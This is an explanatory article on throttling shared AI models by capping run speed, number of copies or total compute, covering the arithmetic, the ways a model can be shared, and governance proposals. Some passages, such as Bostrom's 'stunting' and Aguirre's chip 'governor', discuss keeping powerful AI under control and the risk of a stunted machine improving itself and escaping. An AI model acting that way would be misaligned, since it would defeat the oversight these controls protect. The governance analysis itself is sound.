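# Throttling shared AI models: limits on run speed and on the number of copies as a governance control

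## What does it mean to throttle a shared AI model?

Throttling an AI model means letting someone else use it while limiting how much work they can get out of it. The provider holds the model and may be a company, a government or an international body. The recipient is the country, company or agency that uses it. The recipient gets the provider's own model at full quality, but each copy runs more slowly than the hardware allows, or fewer copies run at once than the recipient would like.

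Throttling an AI model means limiting how many copies of it run, or how fast they run, without making the model less capable. Much of what people expect and fear from advanced AI depends on this quantity of work as well as on intelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. The definition also requires that the computers used to train the model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this combination a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

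### From weights to copies

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Each weight is the strength of a connection between simple processing units in a network, and training adjusts the weights until the network's output is good. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. But the finished weights are a file, and anyone who has an unprotected copy and enough chips can run the model without limit.

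Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and normally generates them one after another. For each new token, the chips must load the model's weights and a stored record of the text so far from memory before they can start on the next token. Each stream of text therefore grows at some number of tokens per second, called its serial speed.

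For throttling, a copy is one stream, meaning a running instance of the model working on its own text. The word is slightly misleading, because each copy doesn't need its own file of weights. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, so many streams can share them. An operator loads the weights once, uses them to advance hundreds of unrelated streams by one token each, and then loads them again for the next token. Engineers call such a group of streams a batch.

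*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) calculates how far an operator could trade copies for speed with 1,000 specialised chips of a kind projected for 2027, running a model with 10 trillion weights. If each chip holds a full set of weights shared by 440 streams, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. If each set of weights is spread over ten chips and shared by only ten streams, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each.

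Memory traffic explains the gap. One of these chips can move 720 terabytes per second. In the crowded arrangement, each step moves 16 terabytes, 5 for the weights and 11 for the records of 440 separate texts, so the chip can run 45 steps per second. In the sparse arrangement, ten chips together move 7,200 terabytes per second, and each step needs only 5.3. These figures are a forecaster's calculations for a hypothetical chip, and they assume that the links between chips cause no delay. By the same calculations, the sparse arrangement is faster but produces less in total, writing only 1.35 million tokens per second across all its copies, compared with 19.8 million for the crowded one.

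### Four ways to share a model

Whether a provider can throttle a model depends on who controls the weights while it runs. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between the model as information, which people can inspect and pass on, and the model as a tool, which people can use without seeing how it is made. The paper compares access to the tool with a keycard that lets its holder into certain rooms of a building.

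The clearest case of throttling is access over a network. The weights stay on machines that the provider owns or rents, and the recipient sends text and gets text back. The provider can count every request and token, and refuse or delay any of them. Commercial providers do this routinely. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, found that all four vendors it examined (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) publish limits on how much each customer may use.

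Some recipients cannot or will not let their data leave the country. A provider can serve them by putting the machines in the recipient's country and keeping control of the software. A broadly similar commercial arrangement appeared in December 2026. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division is making Anthropic and OpenAI models available inside customers' own data centres through Bedrock, its managed service for AI models. The counting works as it does over a network, but the recipient now has physical access to the building, which matters a great deal if the recipient is a government.

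A third arrangement lets the recipient run the machines too. The weights arrive encrypted, and only a secure enclave can unlock them. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read or alter it. The provider writes the speed or copy limit into that program. Shevlane, writing before much of today's hardware existed, called control over locally run models "an uphill struggle". This arrangement is still the least mature of the options. Ansari rates inference inside enclaves as "near-term" because the chips and some cloud support exist, but none of the four vendors offers it through its ordinary model interface. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to approved machines, though its public demonstration ran on synthetic evidence instead of real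 chips.

When a provider releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the file, and the provider cannot throttle the downloaded copies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a provider can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, set rate limits, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. The provider loses all these powers over a file once someone downloads it, and it cannot reverse the release because nobody can recall every copy in circulation. The recipient's chips then determine how fast the model runs and how many copies can run, so an outsider who wants to limit either must limit the chips.

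The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out a seven-step scale of sharing, from models that outsiders cannot access to models that are fully open. The scale goes directly from network access to downloadable weights, with no step for machines on the recipient's premises or for sealed weights. A wary recipient might prefer these two arrangements because they depend less on a foreign data centre. But they also bring the weights closer to people who might want to extract them, and a recipient that extracted them would be in the same position as one that had downloaded an open model.

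### Three caps and one equation

A speed cap limits serial speed, the number of tokens per second that any one copy produces. A copy cap limits how many copies may run at once. A compute cap limits the total computation or number of tokens that the recipient may use in a given period, but lets the recipient decide how to divide it.

A single relation ties the three together:

W = N × s × T

The work done, counted in tokens written, is W = N × s × T, where N is the number of copies, s is the serial speed of each copy, and T is the time they run. The product N × s is the recipient's throughput, the tokens per second from all copies together. The formula gives a ceiling that real use will fall short of, because it assumes that every copy is busy the whole time.

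Suppose a provider lets a recipient run 1,000 copies at 50 tokens per second around the clock. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the copies write 1,000 × 50 × 86,400 = 4.32 billion tokens a day. To cut this to a tenth, 432 million, the provider can allow only 100 copies at the original 50 tokens per second, or keep all 1,000 and slow each to 5 tokens per second.

| | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Tokens per day, all copies | One continuous job of 1 million tokens | The same million tokens in 1,000 independent pieces |
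|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,000 | 50 | 4.32 billion | 5.6 hours | 20 seconds |
| Copy cap | 100 | 50 | 432 million | 5.6 hours | 200 seconds |
| Speed cap | 1,000 | 5 | 432 million | 56 hours | 200 seconds |

Daily totals are the same under the two caps, and so is the time for work that splits cleanly into pieces. But if every step of a job builds on the one before, one copy has to write it from start to finish, so the job's duration is its length divided by s, regardless of N. A million tokens take 5.6 hours at 50 tokens per second. At 5 per second they take 56 hours, because the other 999 copies can't share the work.

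A compute cap of 432 million tokens a day would allow the same total but a different pattern of use. The recipient could run all 1,000 copies at full speed for 2.4 hours and then wait until the next day. For someone who needs a burst of effort at a particular moment, this cap is much looser than the limits in either row of the table.

Commercial rate limits most closely resemble a compute cap with a very short period. In the documents that Ansari collected in May 2026, Anthropic allowed customers 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute on its lowest tier, and 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens per minute on its highest numbered tier. Ansari calls rate limiting the operational mechanism of "capability throttling", which is a fair description of the machinery. But a ceiling on requests and tokens per minute does not slow down a copy that is already generating text, so a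 true speed cap would be a different product from the limits customers face today.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts tokens into human work in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at about 380 words per minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, the example recipient's 4.32 billion tokens are equivalent to 18,000 workers. The second uses software tasks that the evaluation group METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to complete a human working day's worth of these tasks, which lowers the estimate to between 540 and 5,400 workers. A tenfold throttle would reduce either estimate to a tenth.

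Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to all of GPT-5's output in the autumn of 2025, about 19 trillion tokens a day, and estimated that it equalled the work of roughly 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI calls the estimate speculative, and it covers only tasks the model could already do. The interval is too wide for a provider to use the estimate to set a precise cap. The estimate also does not account for how fast the systems run, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a note. Any measure of work in total tokens has this limitation, so it would not distinguish the copy cap from the speed cap in the table, even though the long job takes an afternoon under the copy cap and more than two days under the speed cap.

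A speed cap or a copy cap alone does not determine W either. A recipient limited to 5 tokens per second per copy can get back to 4.32 billion tokens a day by running 10,000 copies, if it has the chips and nobody limits the number of copies. Speed, copies and the length of the model's reasoning can partly substitute for one another, so choosing what to count is harder than the equation suggests.

### Refusals, weaker models and cut-offs

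Throttling differs from refusal, the most familiar way providers already restrict models. In a refusal, the model or a filter around it blocks certain requests, such as instructions for a weapon. Ansari's taxonomy lists output filtering and rate limiting as separate mechanisms. A throttle applies equally to a cancer researcher and a saboteur, whereas a filter depends on what the user asks for. Throttling does little about dangers that fit into a short answer, since even at 5 tokens per second, a 3,000-token set of instructions arrives in ten minutes. A provider worried about these dangers as well as ones that require large amounts of model work would use both controls.

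A provider can also share a weaker model and keep the strong one. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, at first sharing only the smaller versions because it believed they would be less useful for things like fake news. Shevlane judged this a very imprecise control, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses. A weak model may fail at a hard problem however many copies the recipient runs, while a throttled strong model can still solve it, but more slowly or with fewer other problems solved at the same time.

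That contrast holds as long as the throttle doesn't make each answer worse, but with recent models it can. Much of the latest progress comes from inference scaling, which improves answers by using more computation when the model runs, through longer reasoning or more attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a growing source of capability gains since the start of 2025. If a compute cap is so tight that the recipient has to cut the reasoning short, the answers get worse, and the recipient has in effect received a weaker model.

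Cutting off access is the bluntest of these controls. Ansari also lists it separately, as an off-switch that suspends or revokes a running deployment. Throttling is gentler because the recipient keeps a working service and can plan around a known limit. But in most arrangements, a provider that can lower a limit from 1,000 copies to 100 can also lower it to zero, which cuts off access. A recipient that accepts a throttled model therefore has to weigh both the current limit and the provider's power to change it.

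## Who has proposed such limits, and why?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew some of the distinctions behind throttling in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass people at nearly every kind of thinking. He describes three forms such a machine could take. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any group that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

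Bostrom illustrates speed with a human brain simulated on a computer. At 10,000 times the biological rate, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective does best on problems with parts that its members can solve in parallel and check separately.

In Bostrom's terms, a speed cap keeps a shared model from becoming a speed superintelligence, and a copy cap keeps it from becoming a collective one. But a provider may not be able to share only quality superintelligence forever, because Bostrom also argues that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. For example, a recipient could use a slow but brilliant model to design an unthrottled model of the recipient's own.

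The same book lists "stunting" among the ways to keep a superintelligent machine under control. Stunting means limiting the machine's abilities or the information it receives, for instance by running it on slow hardware or with little memory. Bostrom warns that a machine stunted too little may still be clever enough to make itself smarter and escape control, while one stunted too much is no better than ordinary, unintelligent software. His slow hardware is meant to protect people from the machine itself, whereas a provider that throttles a shared model may worry more about what the recipient will do with it. The provider also wants the recipient to keep the model quality that heavy stunting would destroy.

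Later writers have had four main aims: to limit misuse by customers, to keep events slow enough for people to follow, to stop a small group from monopolising power, and to share the benefits of AI without making every recipient the provider's equal. Most of this work consists of arguments and designs, which give reasons for wanting a limit but don't show that it would work.

### Limiting misuse

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, contains an early version of the idea. They discussed "central access" services, in which a company runs an AI system for its customers without showing them how it works. They suggested that such a company could prevent some large-scale harms by limiting the speed of use, because they expected AI to make attacks larger and more numerous. One example was automated spear phishing, in which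 software writes deceptive messages tailored to individual victims. A human fraudster can write only so many of these in a day, and a speed limit would similarly constrain the software.

In 2022, Shevlane included such limits in a broader scheme with two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what, while modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version of it. A quota can serve as either, because it limits both how much a customer can do with the model and how many outputs the customer can collect to train a rival model, a practice called distillation or model stealing.

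Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered over a network from 2020. OpenAI kept the weights private partly because it feared that people would use an open version to mass-produce disinformation. That harm depends heavily on volume, so a quota is a natural way to limit it. But Shevlane mentions quotas only briefly, alongside tools such as vetting customers and forbidding particular uses, which let a developer treat users differently depending on what they do with the model.

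Shevlane argues that structured access need not give AI developers too much power, because governments or independent bodies could set rules about who gets which capabilities, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane also doubts that giving the technology away would spread power evenly. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how others use it. Some tools, such as a company's AI surveillance system, also mainly strengthen people who already have authority, since employees can't use them on their bosses.

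These replies are more convincing within a country than between countries. A domestic customer who objects to a quota can complain to a regulator or vote for a different government, but a foreign government has no such remedy unless a treaty provides one. The objection therefore still largely holds when the customer is a state.

More recent work places the limit on the chip instead of the service. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences issued as cryptographic keys, each unlocking a set number of operations or memory transfers. Once the chip has used up this allowance, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets a new key. One purpose is to make theft and smuggling less rewarding, because a stolen or smuggled chip would lose most of its value when its licence ran out. A government could then allow exports to a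 country where thieves or resellers might divert the chips.

### Keeping humans able to follow events

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to limit everyone's use of powerful AI, whether or not they mean harm. In *Close the Gates*, an essay first published in 2023, Aguirre (2024) calls for an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train any one neural network and a bound on how fast the network runs. Aguirre argues that AI systems may match and then exceed human experts within a few years, and that such systems would disrupt society, politics and the economy much faster than people could manage. They could also improve themselves, which Aguirre thinks would lead almost inevitably to intelligences that nobody can control. Aguirre also argues that people could get nearly all the benefits they really want from weaker systems.

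The worry about the pace of disruption applies most directly to running speed. Even a model that never became smarter could produce plans, software and scientific results faster than officials could read them. A limit on training alone would not solve this problem, because faster chips would keep speeding up the same model.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's later *Keep the Future Human* (2025), proposes a way to meet this demand. It would use security features built into AI chips, similar to those that let a phone's owner lock it remotely after a theft. Aguirre calls whoever controls these features the "governor". By default this would be the company that sells the chips, but several parties could share the role, so that a chip would carry out an instruction only if enough of them had signed it.

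With metered inference, the governor licenses a certain amount of use, counted in time, FLOP or possibly tokens, and the user needs permission for more. If each instalment is small, the governor can turn a model off by withholding the next one. The governor can also impose a "speed limit", which keeps a model from running faster than a set rate. Aguirre suggests that one way to do this is to give each chip a fixed list of the other chips it may connect to. This could work because a copy runs faster when its weights are spread over more chips, as in Dean's calculations, so limiting the connections limits the speed.

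Aguirre also asks governments to set hard limits on the total computation that goes into an AI model's output and on the rate of that computation in FLOP/s. The rate limit is meant to cover a whole system of connected networks and other software, so an operator shouldn't be able to avoid it by replacing one fast model with many slower ones that work together.

The ceilings are meant to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. At least the United States and China would have to decide against building it and then reach an agreement they could verify. Aguirre thinks verification is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The ceilings would apply to a model's developer as well as its customers. Aguirre's tools could also enforce a deal between a provider and a recipient, but a provider that kept its own copies unthrottled would defeat his purpose.

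Aguirre acknowledges several weaknesses. Computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. As chips improve, fewer of them will be needed to reach a fixed ceiling. People will also object on grounds of privacy and surveillance. For someone who wants events to stay at a human pace, the most serious difficulty is progress in algorithms. If better methods let a model do more with each operation, events will speed up at the same FLOP/s, and governments will have to keep lowering the ceiling.

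In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also calls for "speed limits", but he means a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The rule does not limit how fast the model runs.

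### Preventing a monopoly of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, warns that a handful of people could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. It points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. AI systems could replace these people, and could also give a company's executives or a head of state exclusive access to superhuman skill in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy.

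The number of copies is a large part of this threat. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. These figures are projections about AI that did not exist when Forethought wrote, and they assume that such systems need no more computation than a human brain.

As a remedy, Forethought proposes giving a range of trusted people access to powerful capabilities that are too risky to release to everyone. For political strategy and general intellectual work, these people could include board members, employees, auditors, legislators from several parties, officials of friendly governments, and journalists. They "should get the same level of access" as the head of state and the AI project's executives. Forethought would share other capabilities more narrowly. For example, several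 government bodies would oversee military uses, and people securing critical systems would get hacking capabilities first.

This is close to the opposite of throttled sharing, since the trusted outsiders are supposed to be equals. Forethought warns that sharing a model may not be enough if only a few people or organizations have the computing power needed for its best performance. It argues that no team or small group of executives inside an AI project should have significantly stronger AI research capabilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more compute. It adds that projects using a lot of compute could need approval from more people.

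These measures restrict insiders. A cap on outsiders would undermine these measures, because an auditor with 100 copies of a model would struggle to check what an executive was doing with a million. A provider that wants both to keep its lead over other countries and to guard against a coup at home would need to treat foreign recipients and domestic overseers differently, and accept that foreign recipients would be less able to check its leaders.

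### Sharing benefits without parity

Most writing on how to spread the benefits of AI starts from the fear that recipients will get too little. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies three motives for sharing: speeding up growth in poorer countries, giving those countries more control over their own technology, and serving geopolitical goals, such as rewarding countries that follow safety rules or winning markets from a rival. A leading country could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or some of the profits.

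To widen access to finished systems, the paper discusses research to make models cheaper to run, government subsidies, and lower prices for poorer users, all of which would increase use. In early 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, so a year of it came to at least 20% of average annual income in a low-income country. Sending a million tokens to one of Anthropic's leading models and receiving a million back cost about $18, equal to 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. These prices are nearly two years old, but they show that price limits how much many people can use a model even before a provider sets a cap. The paper also cites Google's limit of 50 requests a day for free users of one model as an example of the obstacles to using the best systems at scale.

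Still, Dennis and colleagues describe a problem that throttling might ease. Leading countries may refuse to share resources or access if they expect to lose their competitive advantage. Limiting how much the recipient can run a shared model would let them keep some of that advantage while giving the recipient a first-rate model for research or public services. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful countries may use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones, and an adjustable limit could make this easier.

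Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closer to sharing without parity. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposal models the project on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. Nine countries would found it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes. The project would have a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor overtaking it.

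Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they agreed not to train frontier models themselves. In return, they would get "cheap restricted API access", a share of the equity, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The benefits are meant partly to be fair and partly to give outsiders a reason not to steal the weights or race ahead with unsafe systems of their own.

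Forethought leaves the word "restricted" largely undefined. Its draft treaty lets outsiders buy access only to models that the project has chosen to open up, but sets no maximum for serial speed, copies or tokens. It limits quantity indirectly, because it lets only members buy frontier chips. A country without such chips would depend on the project for most of its AI work, so the project could control the amount by deciding how much to sell and at what price.

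Such a project would itself concentrate a great deal of power, so Forethought proposes dividing control among the founding countries. Each founding country's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. Countries outside the project would have neither safeguard. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong.

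### Rate limits as a general tool

Ansari proposes rate limits to address a gap in the law. Rules for advanced AI are generally based on the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari compares the Act with a revoked American executive order and the United Kingdom's emerging code of practice, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

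Inference scaling makes the gap important, which Ansari illustrates with hypothetical figures. A capability might take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but a model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP might reach the same level by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. The second model would fall well below the EU threshold, although its users could do just as much with it.

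A quota applies at the stage that these rules miss. A provider or regulator can adjust it to change how much inference a customer can do, without installing new equipment. Companies already use quotas to bill customers, prevent abuse and share out scarce capacity. Ansari proposes using them for governance too, and credits two earlier groups of researchers with parts of the idea. One group compared rate limits with the checkpoints regulators use in finance, and the other saw them as something countries could verify under an international agreement.

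Ansari considers the tool for domestic regulation, agreements between countries, industry self-regulation and online marketplaces for computing. Whose quota a government should change depends on its aim. If it fears misuse, it can lower the limits for unvetted customers. If it wants humans to be able to follow events, it also has to limit the developer's own staff, whose internal use of a model may never pass through a customer account. Ansari notes that the law on such internal inference is still undeveloped. A government worried about a coup would put the tightest limits on the company's leaders and give auditors generous ones. One that wanted to share benefits while keeping its lead would limit foreign recipients but not its own companies.

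## What does a recipient lose when each copy runs slower?

A speed cap makes the recipient's work take longer, but the model keeps all of its ability. A copy that writes 5 tokens per second can eventually produce the same proof or program as one that writes 50, provided the recipient may run it for as long as the job takes. For work without a deadline, a speed cap therefore delays what a model can do but does not by itself prevent it. The length of the delay is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much of the job must be done in order and how long the model would have been waiting for something else anyway.

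### Why some work cannot be split

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues illustrate the problem with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many blank squares can be solved independently, so several players could fill them in at once. In a hard puzzle, the blanks depend on one another, so someone has to reason through a long chain of steps. A pile of easy puzzles may take the same total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra players speed up only the easy pile.

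Liu and colleagues define this precisely using a circuit of simple logic gates. Its width is the number of gates that work at the same time, and its depth is the number of successive steps. A problem is parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it and the depth grows very slowly with the size of the input (as a power of its logarithm). Otherwise it is inherently serial. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that changes step by step under eight simple rules. To find a cell's state after a thousand steps, a computer essentially has to work through the earlier steps. Liu and colleagues argue that predicting the movements and collisions of many bodies and answering mathematical questions are also serial. All this assumes that some problems computers can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

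A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of dependent steps before it writes something. Writing out its reasoning lifts this limit, because each new token becomes an input to the next. A speed cap limits how quickly the model can take these steps. In a job that is only partly serial, the earlier rule of length divided by serial speed, s, applies to the longest chain of dependent steps. If that chain is L tokens long, the shortest possible time is:

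t = L / s

Suppose a job takes a million tokens, 100,000 of which must be generated one after another. Even with unlimited copies, the job takes at least 33 minutes if each copy runs at 50 tokens per second, and at least 5.6 hours at 5 tokens per second.

In practice the loss may be smaller. Liu and colleagues note that a problem can be serial in its worst cases even if most cases people meet are easy to split into parallel parts, and that an approximate answer found in parallel may be good enough. A recipient can also move serial work out of the model. For example, the model can write a short program to simulate colliding particles, and a cap on tokens does not slow that program.

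### Waiting time and Amdahl's law

In most jobs, the model also spends time waiting for a software test, a laboratory result or a reply from a person. A speed cap doesn't lengthen these waits.

Let G be the hours the model spends generating text at full speed, and V the hours it spends waiting. Without a cap the job takes G + V. If a cap makes the model k times slower, generation takes kG and the job takes kG + V, which is the original time plus an extra (k − 1)G. Dividing by the original time gives the slowdown of the whole job:

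slowdown = (kG + V) / (G + V) = 1 + (k − 1) × g

Here g is G / (G + V), the share of the original time that the model spent writing.

This is a form of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 considered how much extra processors could speed up a job. If they make a share p of the job k times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k) times faster. The gain never exceeds 1 / (1 − p), no matter how many processors are added, because the rest of the job takes as long as before.

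If the million-token job from earlier, which needs 5.6 hours of generation at 50 tokens per second, also includes 20 hours of waiting, it takes 25.6 hours at full speed. If a cap cuts the model to a tenth of its speed, generation takes 55.6 hours and the whole job takes 75.6, which is only about three times as long.

| Waiting time in the job | Full speed | Model 10 times slower | Model 100 times slower |
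|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 hours | 55.6 hours | 23 days |
| 20 hours | 25.6 hours | 75.6 hours | 24 days |
| 30 days | 30.2 days | 32.3 days | 53 days |

A tenfold slowdown barely lengthens a task that already includes a month of waiting. But waiting makes up less of the total time as the cap tightens, and at a hundredfold slowdown the 20 hours of waiting hardly matter. The possible gains and losses are also unequal for anyone negotiating over speed, because even an infinitely fast model would save only 5.6 of the original 25.6 hours, while a slower one can add any number of hours.

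The formula assumes that the model does no work while it waits for the outside world. If the model could use all of its waiting time to work on other parts of the same job, the job would take as long as the writing or the waiting, whichever is longer, which is 20 hours at full speed and 55.6 hours under the tenfold cap. A threefold slowdown would then add no time, because the 16.7 hours of writing would fit inside the 20 hours of waiting. Real projects fall between these two cases.

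### One long chain or many short ones?

A recipient with plenty of copies might try to get around a speed cap by replacing one long chain of reasoning with many short ones. Researchers have compared the two approaches to find out how best to use a fixed number of tokens. None of the experiments below slowed a model down, so they are only indirect evidence of how far extra copies could make up for a speed cap.

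The strongest result for long chains comes from Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!* They gave models a shuffled list of links in a network and asked which of two end points was connected to a given start. In the simplest version, the network is two separate paths of L links each. The paper proves that, in a simplified model of reasoning, L − 1 look-ups always give the right answer, while an attempt with fewer than about half as many does no better than chance. Taking a vote among many such attempts doesn't help, because each is no better than a guess. In a harder version with junctions, the number of short attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

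The experiments matched the theory. On the hardest version tested, small models trained to write out a full search of the network solved every case, while those trained to write only the shortest path never produced a valid path. Larger models such as Qwen3-32B needed roughly a thousand tokens before they did noticeably better than guessing, and parallel attempts became useful only after that. A thousand tokens take 20 seconds at 50 tokens per second but more than three minutes at 5 per second, however many copies are running.

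Results on ordinary benchmarks conflict. *L1* (2025), by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, found that taking a vote among parallel answers was almost always worse than longer reasoning at the same token budget. *The Sequential Edge* (2025), by Sharma and Chopra, tested five open models on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions. The models made three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each, either independently or with each attempt building on the last. Building on earlier attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B, which scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

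That gap probably overstates the advantage of working in successive attempts. A hard competition problem can easily take more than the 4,096 tokens each attempt was allowed. An independent attempt that reaches the limit is wasted, whereas a successive one can continue from where the last stopped. On the science questions, the gap was often only one or two percentage points.

Other researchers found the opposite. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared parallel reasoning with two ways of making a model continue a single chain. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, parallel reasoning was about 22% more accurate than one and 47% more accurate than the other. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) suggest in *ParaThinker* that this happens because models struggle to recover from a flawed start, which they call "tunnel vision". When they had a small model continue from the openings of its own failed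 attempts, it recovered less often as the openings got longer. They then trained models to follow several lines of thought at once and combine them. Following eight lines raised accuracy over following one by 12.3% for a model with 1.5 billion weights and 7.5% for one with 7 billion. Generating 16 lines took less than twice as long as generating one, so a recipient free to run more copies could get this kind of benefit with little extra delay.

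*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, autumn 2026) examined 27 combinations of methods, models and benchmarks in which a model repeatedly revises its work. In 53.8% of runs, the model got stuck on a set of similar answers within four rounds. With a single model, revision did not consistently solve more problems than the same number of independent attempts. Revision usually did solve more when the runs switched between models at random, because a second model could often find different answers when the first was stuck. A throttled recipient might try this with weaker models of its own. But in a test of different mixtures, exploration was best when the strongest model wrote five answers in six, so the throttled model would still do most of the work at its capped speed.

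Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave five inexpensive models up to four times the budget of a single answer. In mathematics, three parallel attempts and a final choice raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points, while having a model criticise and revise its answer added 0.8 in the two models tested. In programming, two parallel attempts added 6.2 points and revision subtracted 0.5. In multi-step tasks that used apps, drafting several plans and choosing one lowered accuracy by more than 4 points, and regular self-review lowered it by 7.2. Many of the planning failures occurred because a model got the required format wrong before starting the task. But it also matters for throttling that each action in these tasks changes the app, so the model can't discard a bad attempt and make another.

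The graph experiments suggest a way to reconcile these results. Each attempt needs a minimum amount of reasoning to be useful, and beyond that, making more attempts helps more than reasoning for longer. If this holds more widely, extra copies can make up for part of a speed cap, but the recipient still has to wait for each copy to reach that minimum.

### How fast models run today

Leading models write about 50 to 70 tokens per second at standard speed. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, lists 62.2 for Anthropic's model on its page *Claude Fable 5.1* and 71.0 for OpenAI's on *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*. Both models were released in September 2026. Another Artificial Analysis reading for the OpenAI model was 54, so these figures should not be treated as fixed properties of the models.

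Anthropic also lets customers pay for the same model to write up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second, with no change in its capabilities, according to its guide *Fast mode*. The wait for the first token stays much the same. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's fast mode at $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, twice the standard price. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5, so its fast mode should reach about 130. Another Anthropic guide, also called *Fast mode*, recommends it for live debugging and rapid iteration, where a programmer waits for each reply. The standard service is in effect a slower version of the same model, and many customers choose it to save money.

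Smaller models can be much faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a ranking based on Artificial Analysis data from June, lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 222 tokens per second, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at 358 and Inception's Mercury 2 at 1,075. Mercury 2's speed is uncertain, since AI := Driven (2026) reported an independent measurement of about 655. It also isn't comparable with the others, because Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which refines many tokens together instead of writing them one by one. A thousand tokens per second from such a model is therefore not a thousand dependent steps, and Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, diffusion models cannot solve inherently serial problems however many rounds of refinement they use.

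Specialised hardware could raise the speed of ordinary models too. Liu and colleagues point to the Cerebras CS-3, a computer built around a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with very fast memory on the chip. Dean calculated that a hypothetical 2027 chip, described earlier, could reach 1,350 tokens per second per copy. A cap of 5 tokens per second would make a recipient about 14 times slower than someone using GPT-6 Astra at 71 tokens per second, but 270 times slower than someone with that future chip. If the provider never adjusts the cap, its speed advantage over the recipient grows as hardware improves.

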